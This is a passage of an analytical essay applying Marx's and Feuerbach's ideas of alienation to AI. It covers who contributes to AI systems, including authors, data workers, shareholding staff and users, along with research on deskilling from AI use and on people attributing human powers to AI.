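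Finally, "man himself" could mean human beings taken together. Prices rise and fall because of what people do, so the power is human in origin, and it is inhuman only in the sense that nobody intends or controls the result. Marx suggests this in the notes on Mill, where he says that until people organize the world "in a human way", their own community appears to them in an estranged form and their own creation as an alien power. This reading fits the most passages, but it gives up Marx's inference that the power is "some other man than the worker", because a weaver who competes for a job and buys the cheapest calico helps to create the pressure on wages herself. Marx would also have to drop the requirement that whatever rules labor must own, command and benefit, since humanity as a whole doesn't give the weaver orders.

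Rule through owners preserves the most of Marx's argument, and it is compatible with the idea that the market's pressure comes from what everyone does. It still treats the mill owner as the weaver's human master, and it explains why he may have to act as he does. It also allows for the difference in their positions. If he tires of competing, he can sell the mill and live for a while on the proceeds, but she has only her next week's work to sell.

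## Who makes AI systems, and what each group owns and controls

The people who contribute to an AI system such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude may live on different continents. Many of them don't know that they contributed, whereas a weaver and a mill owner at least know of each other.

Engineers first collect huge amounts of text, images and computer code, most of which people produced for other reasons. They train a model on this material by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts it well. Other people then label data, write sample answers and rate the model's replies, and the engineers adjust the model again so that it produces more of what the raters preferred. Once the system is on sale, engineers can also train later models on users' conversations with it.

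The phrase "humanity builds AI" covers all these people. Marx's four forms of alienation suggest asking who owns what each group makes, who directs its work, whether it works only to live, and how the work sets people against one another. The answers are quite different for a novelist, a rater, a rich engineer and someone asking Claude about a sore knee.

### Writers, artists and programmers

A novelist decides what to write and normally owns the copyright. A staff illustrator or a programmer at a bank has less control, since an employer usually sets the task and owns the work. The AI company doesn't direct the activity in either case, and much of the work is older than any of these companies. Marx infers that if the product is alien to the worker, the work was too. That inference therefore fails for the novelist, as it did for the potter whose bowl was stolen.

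The novelist keeps her book, but it has also helped to make a second product, the model, and she owns no part of that. The authors' lawsuit against Anthropic shows how little she can claim. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in 2024, and on July 20, 2026, a federal judge in California gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, four times the legal minimum for ordinary infringement. Many authors will have to share it with their publishers. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the more than 482,000 books on the settlement's list.

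The settlement compensates authors for piracy, not for training. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate websites. Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and authors give up only their claims about how Anthropic acquired and copied their works up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over anything a model produces. They get no share in the model and no say in what Anthropic does with it.

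The writers who receive the money may not be the ones whose books were used to train Claude. ABC News reports that Anthropic trained the chatbot on the pirated copies, but according to the Authors Guild, Anthropic says it used no part of the two pirated collections to train any model it has released commercially. If Anthropic is right, a novelist can receive $3,000 for a book that wasn't used to train any commercially released model, while another whose book Anthropic bought and scanned receives only her royalty on one copy, or nothing if the copy was secondhand.

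### Whether training takes anything from an author

People who defend training argue that it takes nothing from the author. After a company trains a model on a novel, the novelist still has the novel, can still sell it, and writes as well as she did before. Judge Alsup compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’* (2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's models trained on books "to turn a hard corner and create something different". He likened authors' complaints about competition from such models to complaints about schools teaching children to write well.

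The novelist's history partly supports him. She learned to write from other people's books and owes their authors nothing beyond the price of a copy. But nobody else can own the ability she gained, whereas a company owns what a model learns and can run thousands of copies at once. *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders, calls the comparison with schoolchildren absurd because AI can turn out competing works so quickly and on such a large scale. Vincent Chhabria, another judge in the same court, criticized the comparison two days after Alsup's ruling. He still decided his own case for the developer, Meta, because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that its models hurt their sales.

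Authors, then, stand to lose readers and commissions. Britain's handloom weavers similarly lost their trade to the power loom, but nobody needed copies of their cloth to build one. An illustrator whose pictures helped train an image generator may lose customers to it, in which case her past work has helped reduce her income. This is close to Marx's description of a product that turns against its maker. The description fits someone who draws greeting cards better than a famous novelist whose readers specifically want her next book.

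Defenders can also say that contributors benefit as users. The novelist can ask Claude to explain a contract or check a line of Portuguese dialogue. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, suggests that AI may reduce some kinds of alienation by relieving people of tedious tasks or letting them create things in new ways. He also worries that companies draw value from people without their clear consent and with little or no compensation.

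Users do benefit, which is good evidence against any claim that contributors as a whole must grow poorer. Weavers also benefited when cotton cloth became cheap, though they still had no say in how the mill was run. But a person who has never published anything gets the same help from Claude as the novelist does, so that help is hardly compensation for the novelist's contribution. The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that a single book makes so little difference to a model that its author has lost nothing worth complaining about.

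### Data workers

Data workers are much more like the weaver. They label pictures, write sample answers and mark which of two replies is better. In *Vectors for Workers*, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2025) traces the job to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Workers there labeled much of ImageNet, the collection of pictures researchers used to train many early image-recognition systems. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called such labor "artificial artificial intelligence" because people were doing what software couldn't.

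The client owns every label and rating, and usually decides in detail how workers should produce them. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) describes the economist Andrew Friedman's distinction between two ways of managing people. Under "direct control", managers supervise closely and leave workers little to decide. Under "responsible autonomy", they give workers some freedom and try to steer it toward the firm's goals. A rater who applies a long rulebook while being timed is under direct control. Contractors often don't tell raters which company ordered the task, so raters may not know what they are helping to build.

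Pay varies widely by country and type of task. In 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyans who labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 for each hour of that work. In 2025, the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity published a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Like the workers Marx described, many had trouble getting steady work. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and most respondents weren't paid for waiting.

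A union's survey of 160 people can't represent everyone who does this work, and it may have attracted those with complaints. Data workers now include doctors and lawyers, whom AI developers pay well to write and grade answers in their own fields. *Technology creates monsters. The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, published in the socialist magazine International Viewpoint, is therefore too sweeping when it describes AI as a system that exploits millions of data workers. Some of the doctors and lawyers may do the work partly out of interest, but money was probably the main reason for the median American in the survey and for the Kenyans at Sama.

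Data workers also compete with one another for a limited supply of tasks, and sometimes with the systems they help to train. Developers have used human ratings to train models to do part of the rating, so a rater who does her job well may help to reduce the need for raters. Her ratings are used directly to train the model, whereas the weavers contributed to new looms only through the cloth that paid for them.

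### Staff who own shares

An AI company owns the code its engineers write and the models they help to train. Its managers tend to give researchers a good deal of freedom over methods, which Friedman calls responsible autonomy, but the company decides which models to build and whom to sell them to. In these respects the engineers are in the same position as weavers, though they are treated better. Their pay makes them harder to fit into Marx's account, especially when it comes in shares.

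Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that its employees held around 1.8 billion stock options, which let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, values these holdings at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Early hires pull the average up. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, so the median employee probably held about that much.

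These sums are far larger than what other contributors receive. The median worker in the American survey would need more than 1,900 years to earn $44 million. The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, a thousand times the total settlement with authors.

Marx's claim that workers grow poorer the more they produce is false for these employees, and most of them no longer work in order to eat. Much of their wealth stays tied to the company for a time, because employees other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 results. But an employee with $10 million in stock could still sell $1 million of it on the first day. Anyone who stays at Anthropic after that probably likes the work or wants still more money, and Fore notes that the company has tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money.

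The shares end the engineer's dependence on an owner for food and rent, but not for the means to do her work. To build systems like Claude, she needs data centers that cost more than $44 million. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its offering. A few people can persuade investors to fund a new company, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, but then they are owners. Everyone else who wants to do this work has to do it for someone who can pay for the machines.

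The shares also give her very little control over the model. Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Share | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
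| Class F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost every matter | No |
| Class T (a single share) | A trust with five seats for trustees | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Suppose an engineer with 100,000 Class A shares thinks Anthropic shouldn't sell Claude to a particular customer. She can argue with her manager, and perhaps win, because skilled staff are expensive to replace. She can also resign and live on her savings. But she can't outvote the co-founders, even if every other Class A holder agrees with her. Anthropic warns in its filing with regulators that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". The exception is when most of the co-founders can't agree, because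 their votes are then divided in the same proportions as the public's.

Her shares change her relations with other people but do little to improve them. She gains a little whenever Anthropic pays less for books or ratings, and whenever a customer uses Claude in place of hired staff. She may deplore this and give the money away. All seven co-founders, whose stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of a concentration of wealth "that will break society". Her shares don't make her the rater's enemy, but they give her an interest in keeping the rater's pay low, which she wouldn't have if Anthropic paid her only a salary.

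Like Marx's manufacturers, the engineer can also lose wealth when prices fall. According to Cameron, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17. Employees' holdings lost an average of more than $7 million each. An employee other than a founder could have avoided only a tenth of that loss by selling as many shares as the rules allowed at the opening price. A fall in the price of calico could bankrupt a Manchester mill owner, but the engineer was still very rich at the close.

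### Users whose conversations train later models

People who use ChatGPT don't work for OpenAI, and nobody tells them what to ask, but their questions and their complaints about the answers can become training material. Whether this happens depends mostly on company policy. In August 2025, Anthropic asked people with personal Claude accounts to choose whether it could train models on their conversations. Permission was on by default, so users who accepted the new terms without changing the setting agreed. Anthropic said it would keep data for five years if users gave permission and 30 days if they didn't. OpenAI already trained on personal ChatGPT conversations unless users opted out. Both companies excluded business customers' data by default.

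Consent through a default like this is weak. Klenk notes that people may confide more readily in a chatbot that seems sympathetic and patient, without foreseeing how a company will store or reuse what they say. He grants that this openness can help people who would be ashamed to tell anyone else. The man who asked about his knee may be glad he did and still dislike the idea of engineers using the conversation.

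Pasquinelli thinks users are being drawn into production in a stronger sense. He argues that workers can no longer do their jobs without buying tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. They therefore pay to automate part of their own work. This fits a freelance translator who pays for her own subscription and corrects a model's drafts all day, because her corrections may improve a later model that can translate without them. It fits office staff less well, because their employer pays for the tokens and AI companies usually don't train on conversations from business accounts.

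For most users, though, the training data is a by-product of something they wanted to do anyway. They give up some privacy and have no say in the model, but it would be odd to call a chat about a sore knee alienated labor. The term fits the translator better, since she translates for a living.

| Group | Who owns what they make | Who directs them | Do they do it only to live? | How it sets people against one another |
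|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, artists and programmers | They or their employers own the works, and the AI company owns the model | Themselves or their employers | Some do | They may lose customers to a model that learned from all of them |
| Data workers | The client | The client or a contractor | Often | They compete for tasks and help to automate rating |
| Staff with large shareholdings | The company, of which they own a small part | Managers, with some freedom | Rarely | They gain when the company pays others less |
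| Users | The company owns the model, whatever rights users have in their chats | Themselves, or an employer at work | Rarely | Their corrections may improve a competitor in their own trade |

### AI as the product of collective labor

Pasquinelli treats the four groups together because none of them could have made Claude alone. He takes up Marx's later idea of the *Gesamtarbeiter*, or collective worker, which means all the people whose separate tasks add up to one product. According to Adam Smith and the English mathematician Charles Babbage, the division of labor comes before machines. Once managers have split a job into simple operations, an inventor can build a machine that carries them out. Babbage modeled his calculating engine on a French project in which people had computed mathematical tables by dividing the arithmetic into easy steps.

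Pasquinelli applies this to AI on the scale of a whole society. Writing an email or describing a picture draws on knowledge that many people have built up through their work and lives, and a model trained on records of that knowledge can imitate the result. He calls large models an automation of automation, because engineers no longer need to study each job separately before building a machine to do it. Companies that own such models can then collect what he calls a rent on collective knowledge, an income from controlling something everyone helped create.

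This account has a clear advantage over separate claims by authors or raters. No one can say how much of Claude came from a particular novel, and the sums would be tiny if anyone could. But Claude could not have been made without all the human contributions taken together. Counting workers together solved the same problem for the weavers and their looms.

Still, much of what models learn from was not labor in the ordinary sense. People wrote love poems, argued about football and posted pictures of their cats, and calling all this part of a division of labor stretches the idea. Pasquinelli also expects AI to remain dependent on new material made by people, because models trained on other models' output can deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. He saw signs in 2025 that this was already affecting language models. Since then, developers have trained models partly on machine-written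 text and on problems whose answers software can check, and the models have kept improving. The models still draw on people's past work, but future models may need proportionally less of it.

Contributing to an AI model does not by itself entitle someone to own it. An encyclopedia also draws on the knowledge of countless people whom its publisher never pays. Under Leopold's definition, calling AI alienated collective labor requires showing that the model and its contributors belong together and that the separation harms the contributors. Pasquinelli's theory explains how the contributors are connected to the model, but most of the argument for harm has to come from what the model's owners do with it.

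### Who decides

In *Marx on AI*, the economics writer Chris Dillow (September 2026) objects to the word "we" in discussions of technology. He quotes three recent books, including one by the journalist Sarah O'Connor that asks whether we are robotizing ourselves when we think we are robotizing our work. Dillow answers, "There's us and them." He argues that some capitalists will decide how to use the technology, "with regard to their own individual interests", and that talk of what "we" do with it hides this. He acknowledges that O'Connor raises this issue herself, but thinks she and the others don't stress it enough.

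Dillow's examples concern technology used at work. Cameras and barcode scanners let firms watch low-paid workers more closely, which reduced their power. Robots in Amazon warehouses bring goods to people for packing, and one worker there told O'Connor that she "felt more like a machine than ever". Nobody had asked the packers whether they wanted the robots. Dillow's point also applies to how companies build AI, since the raters at Sama had no more say over ChatGPT than the packers had over the robots.

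His objection can also be made against Pasquinelli's collective worker. So far, people have made AI together without making decisions about it together. Yet saying that everyone made AI can easily lead to saying that everyone is responsible for it, including a novelist who learned of her contribution from a lawsuit.

Dillow's division into "us and them" is too simple. An engineer with $10 million in shares belongs to both groups, since she takes orders and also profits from other people's work. Workers also sometimes win a say in how AI is used. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood's screenwriters got a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use it. At Anthropic, owning capital doesn't by itself bring the power to decide. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, and the trustees who choose most of the board earn no profit from the share they hold. Dillow could reply that the co-founders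 have both the money and the votes, and that the trustees must still make sure the company survives competition.

But he is right on the narrower point that contributors don't decide. Authors, raters and users gain no vote for Anthropic's directors by contributing. A novelist could have used her $3,000 from the settlement to buy 36 Class A shares at the offering price. That would have given her 36 votes among billions, and the co-founders' single share would normally have outvoted them all.

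## Whether people lose abilities as AI gains them

A novelist doesn't become a worse writer because Claude was trained on her novel, but she might if she lets Claude draft her next one. Marx applied the impoverishment claim to skill instead of wages when he wrote in "Estranged Labour" that "the more ingenious labor becomes, the less ingenious becomes the worker". Researchers have begun to test something close to this by letting people work with AI and then taking it away.

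Marx's sentence could be true of AI in three ways. People might lose skills they already had, like a doctor who gets worse at finding tumors after relying on software to point them out. Learners might never acquire a skill because AI does their exercises for them. Or people might keep a skill that nobody needs any more. Testing how people perform without AI can reveal the first two kinds of loss but not the third, since a translator with no customers may translate as well as ever.

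### Doctors who already had the skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after.

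The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, even though they had almost 28 years' experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it.

The study can't rule out other causes. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have missed more adenomas. The centers with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be because chance had raised their earlier rates. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused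 the drop.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least five millimeters across. Experienced doctors stayed at about 27% or 28% throughout. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their starting rate.

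Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish result may therefore reflect a temporary habit rather than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a loss among the less experienced doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all of them had gained more than a year of practice since the first. That extra practice could have hidden any harm from AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review that considers both kinds of result, calls the evidence inconsistent.

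Doctors can do very well while they have AI. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish randomized trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. But the trial measured what radiologists and software achieve together. To find out whether the radiologists had kept their own skill, researchers would have to test them before they started using AI and again with it switched off.

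In the Polish study, after AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so AI appeared to help. Both rates were below the 28.4% they had achieved before AI, though the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

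### Learners who use AI

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 as an aid for high school students practicing math. The trial took place at a large school in Turkey in fall 2023, with nearly 1,000 students and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another had one that the researchers had instructed to protect learning, and a third had no AI.

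The ordinary chatbot raised grades on practice problems by 48%. When the students later worked without it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. The protective version raised practice grades by 127% and did little harm once it was taken away. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. In three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total, some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with fractions or reading questions. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

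| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could solve that many without knowing any fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on fractions beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

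The people without AI probably did better because they had warmed up on the earlier problems, while many of those with it had only copied answers. Ten minutes is hardly long enough to make an adult forget fractions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who get used to instant answers find unaided work harder. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who had never had AI. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because the researchers tested people immediately. The participants also had little reason to try hard, since there was no penalty for wrong answers.

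Professional programmers had a similar difficulty. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 of them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code they had never used. Half could ask GPT-4o for help. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the group with access to GPT-4o scored 4.15 points lower. That group hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster either, because some of them spent a long time composing questions.

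The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had typically run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and had to work out the causes themselves. Anthropic, which supported the research, notes that people will need this skill to catch AI's mistakes.

How the programmers used AI seemed to matter a lot. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65% on average, while the four who had AI write everything scored 39% and finished less than three minutes sooner. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may already have been keener to learn. Also, none of the programmers needed Trio for their jobs.

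Learning with AI can also work better than learning without it. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict how practicing writing cover letters with an AI tool would affect others' learning. The forecasters expected them to learn less, but people who practiced with the tool improved more than people who practiced without it. Lira and colleagues think AI can help by showing learners good examples of what they are trying to write. The answer to a fraction problem may teach less than a model letter does, because it is little help with the next problem.

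Most of these studies cover an hour or two, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their own practice generally improved more slowly. This wasn't true of people who had qualified for two elite contests, perhaps because they used AI to add to their practice. The records can't show whether AI caused either result.

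### Whether better AI means a greater loss

Marx wrote that workers become less ingenious as their labor becomes more ingenious. This is a stronger claim than that machines sometimes make people less skilled, and it implies that a better AI should do more harm than a worse one. The trials with GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each used a single model, and their tasks were too different for the results to be compared.

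The closest thing to a test, a comparison of two GPT-4 chatbots in the Turkish school, goes against Marx. The chatbot that helped students more during practice did less harm afterward. The experiments support a narrower claim, that people learn less when AI does the part of a task that would have taught them something.

Better AI might still cause greater losses, because people may hand over more work to it. In the logic-puzzle experiment that *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes, people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to have a larger effect than chatbots, because a programmer who hands over a whole task doesn't have to think of a good question. That is plausible, but their trial didn't include agents.

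The effects of years of ordinary use are also unclear. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning but involve few people, while AI companies' records cover enormous numbers of people but don't show what those people can do alone. For example, a company can see that a student asked for 40 essays in a year, but not whether she could write one herself.

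### Skills that nobody needs

British handloom weavers' wages collapsed after the power loom arrived, but they could presumably still weave as well as before. If Marx's sentence refers to ability, it is false of them. They lost the chance to make a living from weaving, as a translator today may lose the chance to make a living from translating.

A skill that nobody pays for usually dies out because few people bother to learn it. This doesn't always matter. Roman soldiers knew how to make their own boots, and nobody today is worse off for not knowing how. But people can be wrong about which skills they will need, since a skill used only in emergencies can look useless the rest of the time. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, quotes a warning that cosmonauts who spend their flights watching automatic controls may no longer be able to take over if the equipment fails.

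### The pocket calculator and sensible delegation

Millions of people let a calculator do their arithmetic, and few would call them alienated. Guest distinguishes a child who can't yet add from an adult who can. The child can press the right buttons and so may never learn to add. The adult gets the same answer sooner and, according to Guest, loses none of the mathematics she knows. Guest probably understates the loss, since someone who hasn't done long division for thirty years is likely to be slow at it, though she may not miss the skill.

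On Leopold's definition, losing a skill is alienation only if the skill belongs with the person and she is worse off without it. The child's loss meets both conditions even if she hates arithmetic. As Liu and colleagues point out, people who never master fractions can't go on to algebra, so she would lose the chance to do things she might later care about.

Whether losing a skill harms an adult depends on what the skill means in her life. An accountant can let a machine add up her columns and still do everything she values about her job. If the violin restorer let a machine do all her restoring, she would lose the work she looked forward to on Mondays, even if the violins sounded better. Agreeing to hand over the work wouldn't necessarily prevent the harm. Some of the programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial said afterward that they felt "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention.

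It also matters who owns the tool that replaces the skill. Someone who has forgotten long division depends on a calculator that costs a few dollars, belongs to her and works without its maker's permission. A programmer who can no longer find errors without Claude depends on a company that can raise its prices, change the model or close her account. The weaker her skill becomes, the more she needs what the company owns, much as the potter needed her employer's kiln. This case fits Marx best because her loss gives someone else power over her. If she could run an equally good model on her own computer, her position would be closer to that of the person with the calculator.

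### Sidorkin's liberating alienation

Alexander Sidorkin, an education scholar, agrees that people are handing their abilities over to machines, but he thinks they should welcome this "liberatory alienation". In his view, Marx was wrong to treat productive labor as the human essence, since people have always wanted to escape tedious work. Machines took over much of the manual drudgery, and AI is now taking over the mental drudgery. Sidorkin compares the abilities people give up to dead skin, with creativity, agency, love and play underneath. For example, AI can handle the mechanics of writing and leave people the original thinking. He admits that losing a skill can devastate someone who has built a life around it, but he expects society as a whole to gain.

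Sidorkin is closer to Marx than he suggests. Marx did not want to preserve work that people do only because they need to eat. If AI did that work and left everyone free for better things, Marx would have had little objection.

But mechanical work can't always be separated from judgment. Finding errors in a program takes the kind of judgment that Sidorkin wants people to keep, and the programmers who used AI did worst at it. They had encountered fewer of the tedious mistakes that taught the others what to look for. People who already have good judgment can hand over the mechanical work more safely, and the cover letters suggest that some learners can develop judgment from examples instead. A beginner who neither does the mechanical work nor learns from examples may have little original thinking to contribute.

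Sidorkin also says that a washing machine could have freed a washerwoman from drudgery. That would be true of a woman who washed her own family's clothes, but one who washed other people's clothes for money would have lost her customers when they bought machines. Sidorkin partly accepts this point, because he says AI will free people only if they win a political struggle over who controls it. Until then, a translator whose employer supplies the AI may finish her day's pages by noon, but the employer decides whether she goes home or starts on the next day's pages.

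## Whether people project their own powers onto AI

A translator who corrects Claude's drafts all day may come to think of them as Claude's work alone, although the model learned to translate from people like her. Feuerbach thought believers make a similar mistake when they credit God with human powers. Others have since made similar arguments about AI, including the Vatican, which rejects Feuerbach's atheism. Feuerbach's theory gives four conditions for testing the comparison: human origin, apparent independence, loss for the maker and rule over the maker.

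### Human origin

AI meets the first condition more clearly than God does, because nobody doubts that people made it. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note that Pope Francis approved, describes AI as a "pale reflection of humanity" that depends on human designers, writing and labor.

In an excerpt from her book *The AI Mirror*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) compares AI to a bathroom mirror. The body in the glass isn't a second body, or even a poor copy of one. In her view, AI systems trained on human thought and behavior likewise reflect minds without being minds. In a passage quoted in *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror*, she also warns that what these mirrors show is narrower and shallower than the realities they reflect.

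Nieto, in *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication*, draws on Marx to reach a similar view. The "humanization of nature" is Marx's phrase for how people remake the world until it embodies their own abilities. Nieto thinks language models embody abilities such as adjusting one's tone to an audience or recalling a useful phrase. He adopts the sociologist Elena Esposito's idea that a model can take part in communication without understanding any of it. The user writes a prompt, the model recombines traces of what anonymous people wrote, and the user finds meaning in the result. Nieto concludes that the apparent dialogue is "an extended monologue".

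That is true, at most, of humanity as a whole. A man who describes a rash to Claude and learns that it may be shingles has not been talking to himself. If the answer recombines what doctors and patients wrote, he has benefited from their knowledge. But this brings Nieto closer to Feuerbach, who thought that God reflected the whole species rather than the individual believer.

People also shape AI less directly than they shape a bowl. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV writes that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create the conditions for a system to grow and don't design every detail. People bred bloodhounds too, but a bloodhound's sense of smell was never a human power. Models trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers may likewise develop methods that no person ever used, so not all of their abilities need be human ones.

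### Apparent independence

Many people suspect that AI systems have experiences. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences (*Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, 2024). Two thirds thought it had at least some capacity for them, and people who used it more often rated that capacity higher. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, 2025) reports a nationally representative survey in which one in five American adults said that some AI systems were already sentient. The first figure is much higher partly because it includes everyone who didn't completely rule the idea out. Both surveys date from 2023, when the systems were far weaker.

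Vallor thinks these people have mistaken a reflection for a face, and she told Nautilus that even experts get fooled. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, she says the illusion arises partly because AI, unlike a bathroom mirror, can keep producing something like a human reflection when the people it reflects are absent.

In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026), Leo XIV raises a different worry, that affectionate, always available chatbots surround people with "a world of mirrors" and so keep them from meeting others who differ from them. In the encyclical, he adds that users may gradually stop wanting human company even if they know they are talking to a machine. If he is right, correcting people's beliefs about AI would not remove the harm.

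The second condition fits AI less well in another respect. Feuerbach's God only seems to act apart from his makers, but an AI agent can work on a task for hours without anyone choosing its next step. People who say that it acts on its own may be describing its behavior correctly, even if they are wrong about its inner life.

### Loss to the maker

Feuerbach argued that believers who credit God with all goodness come to think of themselves as wicked. Praising AI doesn't obviously require thinking less of people, since a reader can admire a poem by Claude and still think people write good poems.

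Vallor fears a less direct loss. Erhardt Graeff's *The AI Mirror Book Review* (2025) quotes her warning that people could surrender their capacity to govern themselves, "Not because we won’t have it", but because they can't see it in the mirror. AI models project patterns from past data. If officials treat a projection of crime or school results as certain, they may stop looking for ways to change the outcome. This is close to Feuerbach's idea of loss, because people would still have the power to act differently but would stop seeing it as theirs.

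The board game Go offers some evidence on both sides. The champion Lee Sedol, who had lost to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016, retired in 2019 and explained that even the best human player would now face an entity that could not be defeated. But professional players as a group learned from such programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that players made markedly better decisions and tried more new moves after the programs appeared.

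### Deference to AI advice

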